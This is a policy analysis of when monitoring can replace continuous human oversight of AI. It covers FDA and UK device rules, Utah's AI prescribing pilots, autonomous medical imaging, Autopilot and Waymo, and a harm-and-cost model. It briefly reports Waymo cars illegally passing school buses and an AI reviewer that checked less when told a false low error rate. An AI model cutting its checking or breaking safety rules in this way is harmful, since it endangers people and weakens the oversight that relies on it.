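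The FDA's rules for medical devices after release rely largely on reports. Manufacturers must handle complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. The FDA can order a manufacturer to study a device after release, but there is no general duty to measure whether an AI device remains accurate at each hospital. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, which suggests it had not settled on a method.

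The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device, how the company will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. This shifts some scrutiny from the individual update to the procedure for making it, and works only if the company notices when an update has made the device worse.

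A 2026 FDA discussion paper sets out two axes for devices that use generative AI, independence (how far the device acts without a clinician) and consequence (how much harm an error could do). A tool that drafts a letter for a doctor to edit would be low on both. Software that changed a heart patient's medication by itself would be high on both, and would presumably need much stronger safeguards. A tool that only advises a surgeon, but whose bad advice could be fatal, would be high only on consequence.

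The paper's axes are close to the AI Act's "level of autonomy" and "risks", so regulators on both sides of the Atlantic seem to be asking similar questions. But independence is hard to judge from a device's description. If doctors accept nearly everything an advisory tool suggests, the tool acts more independently in practice than its description implies. Monitoring could measure that difference, but the paper is a basis for discussion and doesn't require anyone to measure it.

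In December 2026 the FDA signed a contract with ECRI, a nonprofit that had expanded its reporting network to cover AI errors in August. ECRI receives reports directly from clinicians and hospitals, who send very few to the FDA's own database. The contract could therefore help fill a serious gap, but it doesn't by itself require hospitals to look for errors. The FDA also doesn't control every part of medical AI. Some states, including Utah, have waived their own rules to allow trials.

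### Great Britain and South Korea

Great Britain has no AI act, but its medical device rules also cover software. Under regulations in force since 16 June 2025, manufacturers must plan and run post-market surveillance, report serious incidents and watch for rising trends in less serious ones. Tracking these trends matters for AI because a small increase in errors may be visible only across many patients.

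According to the UK government's guidance *Introduction and scope*, even devices allowed onto the market under an exceptional authorisation must meet conditions that include monitoring in use. But if a manufacturer stopped supplying a device model before the newer rules began, the older surveillance requirements still apply. A hospital may keep using software covered by those older requirements for years, while its patients and equipment change.

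The MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, set up a National Commission in September 2025 to recommend a new framework for AI in 2026. It collected evidence until February 2026 on questions including how to detect problems early as AI systems change, and how to divide responsibility among manufacturers, healthcare organisations and clinicians. Dividing responsibility is the harder question for monitoring, because British device law makes manufacturers responsible for most of the surveillance, while hospitals know what happened to the patients.

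South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires both human supervision and incident monitoring, but for different systems. Operators of high-impact AI, which includes systems used in hiring, lending and eligibility for public services, must ensure that people manage and supervise it. They must also have a risk management plan and measures to protect users, and keep records of what they did. An explicit duty to monitor and respond to safety incidents applies to systems trained with very large amounts of computing power.

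A Korean version of the benefits system would need human supervision but might be far too small for the explicit monitoring duty to apply. Its operator could still include monitoring in its risk management plan, and a good plan would. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the law's early effect will depend largely on whether operators are willing to comply.

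## Prescribing, image reading and driving with less human supervision

Regulators rarely specify when people may stop checking every decision an AI system makes. Utah does, in contracts that waive parts of state law for one company at a time. In its prescribing pilots, physicians start by approving each prescription and move in stages towards reviewing a sample. The pilots have produced little evidence so far. Medical imaging and driving have longer records, including a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women and tens of millions of miles in cars with nobody at the wheel.

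### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system from Doctronic could renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the programme the first of its kind to get a US state's approval. A patient proves who they are and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks this against Surescripts, a record of the patient's prescriptions, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or refers the case to a physician. It can't start or change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, and it covers only about 190 drugs.

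The state's contract with the company, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out three stages of review:

| Stage | Patients | When a physician reviews the renewal | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Before it goes to the pharmacy | All |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Afterwards | All |
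| 3 | Everyone else | Afterwards, once a month | 5–10% |

Press accounts differ on these numbers. Fortune (2026) reported that a doctor would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, followed by 10% of the rest, but the contract sets the first stage at 250 patients in total. Its drug list has at least nine categories, so Fortune's version would have required at least 2,250 reviews before the AI could work unchecked in all of them. The Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello also reads the contract as setting stages of 250 patients and then 1,000, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a 10% sample, but the contract requires physicians to review every renewal in that stage. The state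 can amend the plan in writing, so practice may eventually differ from the original text.

The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score. Utah was stricter with Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

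### The first five months of renewals

Utah published Doctronic's first results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before deciding on the rest. They thought 31% of the escalations were overly cautious. So out of 100 requests, the AI and the first physician agreed to renew about 66, and the AI escalated about nine that physicians thought it could have renewed itself.

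A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises the figure from 91% to 97%, according to Fierce Healthcare. The second review could not have lowered the figure, because it left out the renewals that the first physician had approved, and the second might have questioned some of those.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. Doctronic's physicians also seem to have known what the AI recommended, since the contract has them review each "AI-generated renewal decision" and doesn't require hiding it until they have made their own. In a labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, crowdworkers agreed with an AI model's answers much more often when they saw them first. Physicians checking a familiar drug are probably harder to sway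 than crowdworkers labelling quotes, but 91% probably still overstates how often they would have reached the same decision independently.

The physicians judged each renewal on information that the AI had collected, so hiding the AI's answer from them would not make their judgments fully independent of it. In a policy memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) acknowledged that Surescripts lacks much of what a full medical record might include, such as kidney tests, a recent pregnancy or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder. If the patient doesn't mention the pregnancy, the AI and the physician can make the same mistake.

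The office considered requiring access to patients' records but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share them or accept a free video appointment. It reasoned that a strict requirement would exclude many people with no regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate. It also noted that busy clinics often renew prescriptions with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already issue some emergency refills from the pharmacy's records alone. Those comparisons are fair, but the office conceded that a patient's long-term record matters most in chronic disease, which Doctronic's patients have.

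### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because a patient may need a different dose or may have developed a side effect. It added that patients who keep renewing without such a decision can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

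The state refused the next day. Its main reason, given in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), was that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It added that the board's role was advisory and that outside medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. The reply is convincing about the risk to patients in April, but the board also objected to letting the system later renew prescriptions by itself. Public review of a pass mark for the second stage would have answered that objection better.

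Other groups shared the board's concern. Public Citizen (2026), a US consumer advocacy group, warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying at most minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

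Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first stage. Doctronic's founders had said that tens of thousands of patients could use it in the first year. Either far fewer had used it, or the company and the state had continued full review beyond the 250 patients that the contract requires. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. The contract was signed in October 2025 for 12 months and allowed one extension of up to a year. Utah has meanwhile expanded the programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three new pilots that could eventually provide care without human review.

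### What 250 patients can prove

By the rule of three, if no errors of a given kind turn up in 250 cases, the true rate is probably below 1.2%. For Doctronic the limit is higher, because only renewals can expose a patient to a wrongly renewed drug. If 250 patients make one request each and the AI recommends renewing 72%, physicians see 180 renewals, and the limit is 3/180, or 1.7%. As many as 333 of 20,000 renewals a year could then be dangerous, even though physicians had found none in the first stage. If physicians notice only 80% of dangerous renewals, the number rises to about 417.

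The second stage, with 1,250 patients and about 900 renewals, would lower the limit to 0.33%, or 67 dangerous renewals a year. But that limit applies only if the system stays the same. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications after learning which escalations were overcautious. Each change could let through cases that the earlier version would have escalated, so the count should start again.

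Neither quota can establish that a particular drug is safe. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, physicians see an average of 1.3 patients per drug, and probably none for the rarer ones. Expert judgement was quicker. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed asking about bleeding before each refill and sending any positive answer to a physician, as well as requiring regular appointments and current laboratory results. The same memorandum had described the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so the original selection was evidently less cautious than it seemed.

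In the third stage, a physician would review 5–10% of renewals each month. If reviewers recognise 80% of the errors they see, the system would make an average of 12.5 to 25 errors of a given kind before they caught the first. A patient might also finish a 30-day supply before the monthly review. Escalation, pharmacists and patients' complaints would have to catch the urgent cases.

### First prescriptions for acne

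In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the system chooses from treatments approved in advance. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system prescribes only treatments applied to the skin and does not cover severe acne. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

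The published accounts agree on the number of patients in each stage but not on how physicians check them. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) relies on a post by the company:

| Stage | ABC News | ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve each prescription | One physician approves each prescription |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | A physician reviews cases afterwards, daily |
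| After that | 10% sample each month, plus all escalations and side effects | A sample each week |

Two physicians who judge separately can show how often doctors disagree with each other about acne, which makes it easier to interpret their disagreements with the AI. But "independently" may mean only that neither physician sees the other's verdict. Both could still see the AI's prescription before deciding.

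To advance to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. In the first stage, the agreement requirement allows five disagreements in 100 cases. A system with a true disagreement rate of 8% would still meet it about 18% of the time. If none of 100 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, or 0.6% if there were none in 500. These limits would be worrying for heart drugs, but doctors have decades of experience with mild acne creams, so the pilot is mainly testing whether the AI chooses sensibly among them.

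The state also seems to have learned from its first prescribing contract. In its general terms of service, Doctronic claimed that it could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed changing those terms months after launch. With Nolla, it addressed the problem in advance. Their contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids user terms that limit the company's liability for harm from the AI's outputs and provides for outside auditors whom the state has vetted.

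A state contract cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

### Eye photographs that no doctor reads

Autonomous image reading has been legal in the United States since 2018, when the FDA authorised IDx-DR. The system examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, which can lead to blindness if untreated. A staff member in an ordinary clinic takes the pictures. No clinician needs to interpret them before the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

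Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested autonomous software for detecting diabetic retinopathy in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (2018). They recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics and compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which used better photographs and additional scans. Among the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software detected 173 of them, or 87%, and correctly cleared about 90% of the others.

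The software therefore missed 25 people, or about 4% of everyone it cleared. The reading centre couldn't see the software's verdicts, so its readings are better evidence than agreement from physicians who have seen the AI's answer. But the result comes from a trial at ten clinics. A clinic that uses the system today normally gets no second opinion on the people the software clears, so it can't tell whether a new camera or a different group of patients has led to more misses. To find out, it would have to send specialists a random sample of cleared patients' photographs. The yearly test can catch a missed patient later, if the patient returns and the software doesn't repeat its mistake.

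An autonomous system can also reach people who would otherwise go unexamined. In a 2024 randomised trial by Risa Wolf and colleagues, 164 young people with diabetes received either an AI eye test at their usual clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone offered the AI test completed it, while only 22% of the others had an eye examination within six months. When most patients miss the specialist examination, an AI test finds far more disease overall, even if it misses 13% of cases in the people it tests. Where patients can easily see a specialist, though, the comparison would favour the specialist.

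### Chest X-rays that the software calls normal

Oxipit's ChestLink writes reports only for chest X-rays that it classifies as clearly normal, and radiologists read the rest. European rules have allowed its autonomous use since 2022. The company recommends first auditing a hospital's old images, then having people check the software's reports for a period, and only then letting it work alone.

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Louis Plesner and colleagues ran the ChestLink software on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists had judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal and 429 normal. The software flagged all but ten of the abnormal X-rays, including 616 of the 617 with critical findings. It classified only 120 of the normal X-rays as clearly normal, so it would have spared radiologists just under 8% of the work.

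The usual measure of these results, a sensitivity of 99.1%, is flattering. The software would have released 130 reports without a person reading the image, and ten of those (7.7%) would have wrongly described an abnormal X-ray as normal. However, the hospitals' original reports had identified only 72% of the abnormal X-rays, though some of the omitted findings may have been old or unimportant. A hospital would therefore need to assess the consequences of the ten misses and keep checking a sample of released reports. Because the study used old images, it can't show whether radiologists would read images differently once the software had removed the easiest cases.

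### One reader or two in the MASAI trial

Breast screening in Europe usually involves two radiologists reading each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which women needed both. More than 105,000 women took part in 2021 and 2022 and were randomly assigned to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the software scored each scan for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and on higher-risk scans the software also marked suspicious areas.

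The most important result took two years to collect. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled scan. Some grew quickly after the scan, but others were visible and missed, so a rise in their number would suggest that fewer readers meant more missed cancers. Veronica Hernström and colleagues published the screening results in 2025, and Jessie Gommers and colleagues followed with the interval cancers in January 2026:

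| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The rate of false alarms was almost the same, about 1.5% of women. The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a rate 35% lower in the AI group to one 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of less than 20%, so the trial narrowly established that AI-supported screening was no worse by that standard.

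This is stronger evidence than either of the Utah pilots could produce, because the trial had a comparison group and recorded what later happened to patients who were not recalled. The trial supports giving less human attention to low-risk scans, but a person still read every mammogram, so it does not show what would happen if nobody did. Some of the extra cancers may also have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm, and longer follow-up would be needed to tell.

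The trial also shows that interval cancers, the best outcome measure, are slow to reveal a problem. If an update made the software underestimate the risk of one type of tumour, a screening programme that watched only interval cancers might take two years to notice. To detect the error sooner, it would have to check score distributions and reread a sample of single-read scans.

### Drivers who must watch the road

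Driver assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot rely on live supervision. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver has to watch the road and take over immediately if something goes wrong. The driver's job resembles the clock-watching task in Norman Mackworth's wartime experiment, except that a missed signal can be fatal.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA had enough detail on 109 of these to estimate when the hazard became visible. In 59 of the 109, an attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before the crash, during which a car at 60 miles an hour travels 440 feet. In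 19 of those 59, the driver could have seen it at least ten seconds before.

NHTSA also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to play a part. It concluded that Autopilot let drivers do too little for a system that needed so much supervision. In December 2023, while the investigation was still open, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings and controls through a software update. NHTSA then opened a second inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because crashes had continued.

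These findings show how supervision fails but not how often, because an investigation of crashes leaves out the times a driver looked up soon enough to prevent one. NHTSA also did not compare crashes per mile with and without Autopilot, so its figures can't show whether drivers were safer without the system.

The problem extends beyond Tesla. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, rated 14 partial automation systems from several manufacturers on their safeguards, including how well they check that drivers are watching the road. It rated 11 as poor and only one as acceptable.

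### Taxis with nobody at the wheel

Waymo's driverless taxis have no human driver to take over. When a car is unsure, for example because roadworks block its lane, it can send a question to remote staff. They answer or suggest a route, but the car keeps control of the steering and brakes. The company told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 of these staff were on duty at a time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is more than 40 cars per person, too many to watch every journey, so the arrangement depends on the cars sending questions when they need help and on monitoring afterwards. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving.

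In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared crashes involving Waymo's cars up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death, though this figure is based on very few crashes and has a plausible range of 39% to 99%. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. Waymo's later figures, for 127 million miles up to September 2025, still showed about 90% fewer serious crashes.

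Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, but outsiders can check much of the crash data because the company has to report it to NHTSA. In a 2024 study, researchers from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those against human drivers. Waymo also did better on this measure, with 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries.

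Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion of this kind. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers. The figure again comes from the rule of three, because drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million. A fleet that has had fatal crashes needs more miles, even if it was not at fault.

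Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of these came after the company said it had updated its software to fix the problem. No child was hurt, so a study of injuries would have counted none of the 19. Cameras on the buses recorded the violations, and Waymo recalled its software in December. Remote staff can make mistakes too. In January 2026, according to the National Transportation Safety Board, a car sent a query about whether a school bus had its signals on, and a remote worker wrongly answered no.

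Monitoring through crash reports also depends on companies telling the truth. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the federal regulator, NHTSA. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. Without video, regulators might never have learned about the dragging.

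### Why Autopilot and Waymo are hard to compare

The two companies' cars differ in much more than supervision, so these records don't show that removing the supervising driver made cars safer. Waymo uses laser sensors and detailed maps and operates in areas it has chosen, while Tesla drivers can use Autopilot on roads across the country. Kusano and colleagues covered mostly city streets, but Autopilot users do much of their driving on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile but happen at higher speeds.

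The figures also measure different things. Waymo's studies compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation examined selected crashes to determine what the driver had been doing. NHTSA's data on Teslas were also incomplete, because Tesla usually learns of a crash automatically only if an airbag or similar device deploys, which happens in about 18% of crashes that police record. Waymo can examine footage from every car in its fleet, including footage of minor scrapes.

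The fairest test would run the same cars on the same roads, some with a supervising driver and some with nobody at the wheel. Waymo has used both arrangements, but it generally removes the driver from an area after the software has improved there. If its later driverless miles have a lower crash rate than its earlier supervised ones, the cause could therefore be the better software, the missing supervisor or both.

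## When monitoring can replace continuous oversight

Few organisations can run a trial with 100,000 people before they stop approving every AI decision, so most will have to estimate what they would lose by stopping. They can start by comparing the harm that remains under continuous oversight with the harm that remains under monitoring, and then correct for what that comparison leaves out.

### A refund and a prescription

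Suppose an AI system makes V decisions a day and gets a share p of them wrong, and each wrong decision does an average harm h if nobody corrects it. If approvers recognise a share d of the errors, the harm left each day is

approval: V × p × h × (1 − d)

Under monitoring, a reviewer reduces the harm only by reading the wrong decision, recognising the error and correcting it while some of the harm is still reversible. If reviewers read a share s of the wrong decisions, and a correction undoes a share r of the harm, what remains is

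monitoring: V × p × h × (1 − s × d × r)

Two hypothetical systems each make 10,000 decisions a day. A tax office's system wrongly holds back 2% of refunds, and each delay costs the taxpayer €20 in charges and trouble. A correction undoes 90% of that harm. A prescribing system chooses the wrong drug in 0.2% of cases, with an average harm of €5,000 because a few patients suffer badly. A correction undoes only 10% of this harm because most patients have taken the drug before anyone reviews the case.

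In both cases, staff recognise half the errors they see, and monitoring means reading a random 2% of decisions. Each check takes five minutes and costs about €2.08 at €25 an hour.

| Per day | Delayed refund | Wrong drug |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if nobody checks | €4,000 | €100,000 |
| Harm left under approval | €2,000 | €50,000 |
| Harm left under monitoring | €3,964 | €99,900 |
| Staff cost of approval | €20,833 | €20,833 |
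| Staff cost of monitoring | €417 | €417 |
| **Harm and cost, approval** | €22,833 | €70,833 |
| **Harm and cost, monitoring** | €4,381 | €100,317 |

Approval leaves less harm than monitoring in both cases. Because s and r can't exceed 1, monitoring can at best match approval with any other numbers, unless reviewers are better than approvers at recognising errors. Monitoring is the better choice for refunds only because approval costs ten times as much as the harm it prevents.

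Reading more files helps only if the harm is reversible. If the tax office reviewed every refund decision afterwards, the remaining harm would fall to €2,200, close to the figure for approval. If the prescribing service did the same, €95,000 would remain.

An organisation that is uncomfortable putting a price on an injured patient can instead calculate the price at which its choice would change. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this the break-even defect cost and calculates it for AI tools that save time but let more errors through. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and adds three errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

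For the tax office, monitoring saves 4.9 minutes per decision and lets through about one more error per hundred decisions. It is worthwhile if the harm from each extra error is less than the value of 500 minutes of staff time, or about €208. At the benefits agency, which has the same error rate, a small overpayment probably does less harm than that, and a wrongful refusal of income support does more. That supports having staff approve every refusal but check only a sample of grants.

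### What the comparison leaves out

The formula treats every error as separate, but many come from a fault that the provider can repair for all later cases. Suppose one fault gives five patients a day the wrong drug. If approvers stop half of these prescriptions but treat each as a one-off, they will let through 625 in a year of 250 working days. Reviewers of a 2% sample would catch the first case after 20 days on average. If the provider then repaired the fault immediately, 100 patients would have received the wrong drug.

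In general, monitoring leaves less harm from a fault than approval does if the provider repairs it within (1 − d) × N days, where d is the share of errors that approvers catch and N is how many days the fault would otherwise last. The limit is 125 days in this example, but only 12.5 if approvers catch 95% of the errors. Repair can therefore make monitoring the less harmful option even when the harm is irreversible. However, this is an argument for analysing records, which approvers can also keep. If they wrote down why they rejected each prescription, they would produce two or three reports of the fault every day, and the provider could repair it much sooner.

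Approval also delays correct decisions. If it holds every refund for a day, and a day's wait costs each taxpayer 50 cents, the delay does €5,000 of harm, more than all the errors combined. For prescriptions, waiting would cancel approval's advantage if it caused an average of about €3 of harm per patient. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, acknowledge that human review can hinder swift decisions in medical emergencies.

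Approvers sometimes overturn correct decisions. The tax office's approvers prevent 100 errors a day, but if they wrongly reverse 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, they introduce 98 new ones. The prescribing service's approvers stop only ten wrong drugs a day, so wrongly changing one correct prescription in a thousand would cancel that benefit. Later reviewers can make the same mistakes, but they check far fewer files.

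Finally, d falls when approval requests become too frequent or rushed. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposed design for software built around AI agents, also warns of this. For prescriptions, approval stops being worthwhile once approvers catch fewer than about one error in five. But the comparison only ranks the two arrangements, and monitoring would still leave nearly 20 patients a day with the wrong drug. In that situation, the service should not use the system for those prescriptions at all.

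Even tireless reviewers may check less as a system improves. Lijo models a worker who needs five minutes on average to find an error when there is one, ten minutes to repair it, and 600 minutes to deal with one that gets through. Checking saves time only if the system is wrong more than 0.85% of the time. Above that rate, the worker checks just long enough to leave an uncaught error in 0.85% of the work. The worker therefore catches about 92% of errors when the system is wrong 10% of the time, 58% at 2%, and none at 0.85%. In this model, a better system saves time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through until it is good enough to use unchecked.

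Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs containing nine figures each. When the reviewer was told an error rate ten times lower than the true one, it checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it was told the true rate, and the share of briefs in which it let a wrong figure through rose from zero to 22.5%. People may behave differently, but an employer who tells approvers that a system is almost never wrong should probably expect them to check less.

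### Where monitoring is enough

Monitoring works best when harm is small or builds up slowly. If harm grows evenly over L days and a correction comes after t days, the share that the correction prevents is

r = 1 − t / L

If a delayed refund does its harm over 60 days and is corrected after six, monitoring prevents 90% of the harm, as the table shows. For drugs, whether monitoring can replace continuous oversight depends on the mistake. A monthly review that finds errors after 15 days on average is useless against a drug that injures people within two days, but it would prevent 96% of the harm from a slightly low dose that does its damage over a year.

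Errors also have to be visible. A taxpayer waiting for money will probably complain, while one who received too much may not. Suppose complaints and alarms bring 60% of the wrongly delayed refunds to a reviewer, who recognises 90% of them as errors because the taxpayer has explained the problem. The remaining harm then falls to €2,056, about the same as under approval, though staff read only a small part of the files.

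High volume favours monitoring because faults appear sooner and approving every case takes more staff time. In a small office that decides 50 cases a day, a fault that affects one case in a thousand would appear about once every 20 working days, and reviewers of a 2% sample would need about eight years on average to catch it. Approving all 50 cases takes roughly four hours a day, so the office may as well use continuous oversight.

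Monitoring can replace continuous oversight only if someone has clear authority to suspend the system. Before relying on monitoring, an organisation should hold at least one drill in which it stops the system, restores an earlier version and times both steps.

### Where approval or live supervision is better

Approval is better when harm is large, quick and permanent, provided approvers have time to judge each case and catch a good share of planted errors in tests. Without such test results, an organisation would be paying for approval based on an assumed value of d.

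Live supervision suits actions that unfold over minutes, where a person can see trouble developing and interrupt it. Mitchell and colleagues add that it suits AI agents in particular because nobody can list in advance all the sequences of actions a flexible agent might take, so tests before release and fixed limits will miss some.

Kandikatla and Radeljić try to turn such considerations into a general rule. They grade a system by how far its output determines the decision and how bad a mistake would be, much like the FDA's axes of independence and consequence. They also include the chance that someone would detect the mistake before it did harm. Bank loans rank highest, so a loan officer makes the final decision. Hospital appointments rank near the bottom, so the system books them and staff step in when something looks wrong.

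Their rule fails when severe harm can happen quickly. They would require human confirmation, or strict human authority, when a self-driving car manoeuvres to avoid a collision. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels 88 feet in the second it might take someone to read the request. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes and tests software, proposes a more sensible rule. If a competent reviewer needs more time than the situation allows, the AI should act within preset limits instead of waiting for approval.

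### A claim to a human decision

Some people would object to having software decide their case even if it made fewer mistakes than any official. Reuben Binns gives one reason in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). Individual justice means assessing each case on its own merits, while a statistical model treats a person as similar to earlier cases. For example, an official can recognise a good reason for a gap in someone's income even if no earlier applicant had that reason.

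In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue on more political grounds that in a democracy, people who exercise certain kinds of judgement should be subject to the same kinds of judgement themselves. A judge can imagine being on trial and could one day be tried. Software can't do or undergo either, so the objection would remain even if the software were perfect.

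The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that the case for a right to a human decision is weak, partly because human decisions are also often biased and hard to explain. Huq would rather give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. On that view, good monitoring would help the benefits agency's applicants more than having a handler sign off on decisions.

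Having a person sign off on a decision is also a poor way to respect someone's dignity. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers want people in automated processes for many reasons, including to correct errors, protect dignity and take responsibility. A person who does one of these jobs well may do another badly. A handler who spends five minutes on a file without speaking to the applicant might catch errors but hardly gives the applicant a hearing. An official who hears an appeal does give one, even though the decision has already taken effect.

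The claim to individual treatment favours whichever arrangement lets applicants explain their circumstances to someone who can change the result, so it doesn't clearly favour approval over later review. Under monitoring, applicants would need an appeal that they know about and can manage to use, which many people now lack. The argument from role reversal is harder to satisfy through later review, because most people would never have had a human judge. That argument has little force for a late tax refund, but for prison sentences or the removal of a child it seems strong enough to require a human decision whatever the error rates.

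### Who answers for a harm that nobody reviewed

When a person must approve every decision, someone is named as responsible for each file. If people review only a sample and the system wrongly refuses someone whose file nobody read, there may seem to be nobody to hold responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), arguing that the makers of a machine that learns can't fully predict what it will do, and so can't fairly take all the blame.

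One reply is that the person recorded as approving a decision is often the wrong one to hold responsible. The approver may become Elish's "moral crumple zone", and Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning that even patients who take part in decisions about their care could become scapegoats for an opaque system. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven also argue that people can control a system without approving its actions, if it responds to the relevant human reasons and at least one person involved in its design or use understands it and accepts responsibility for its effects.

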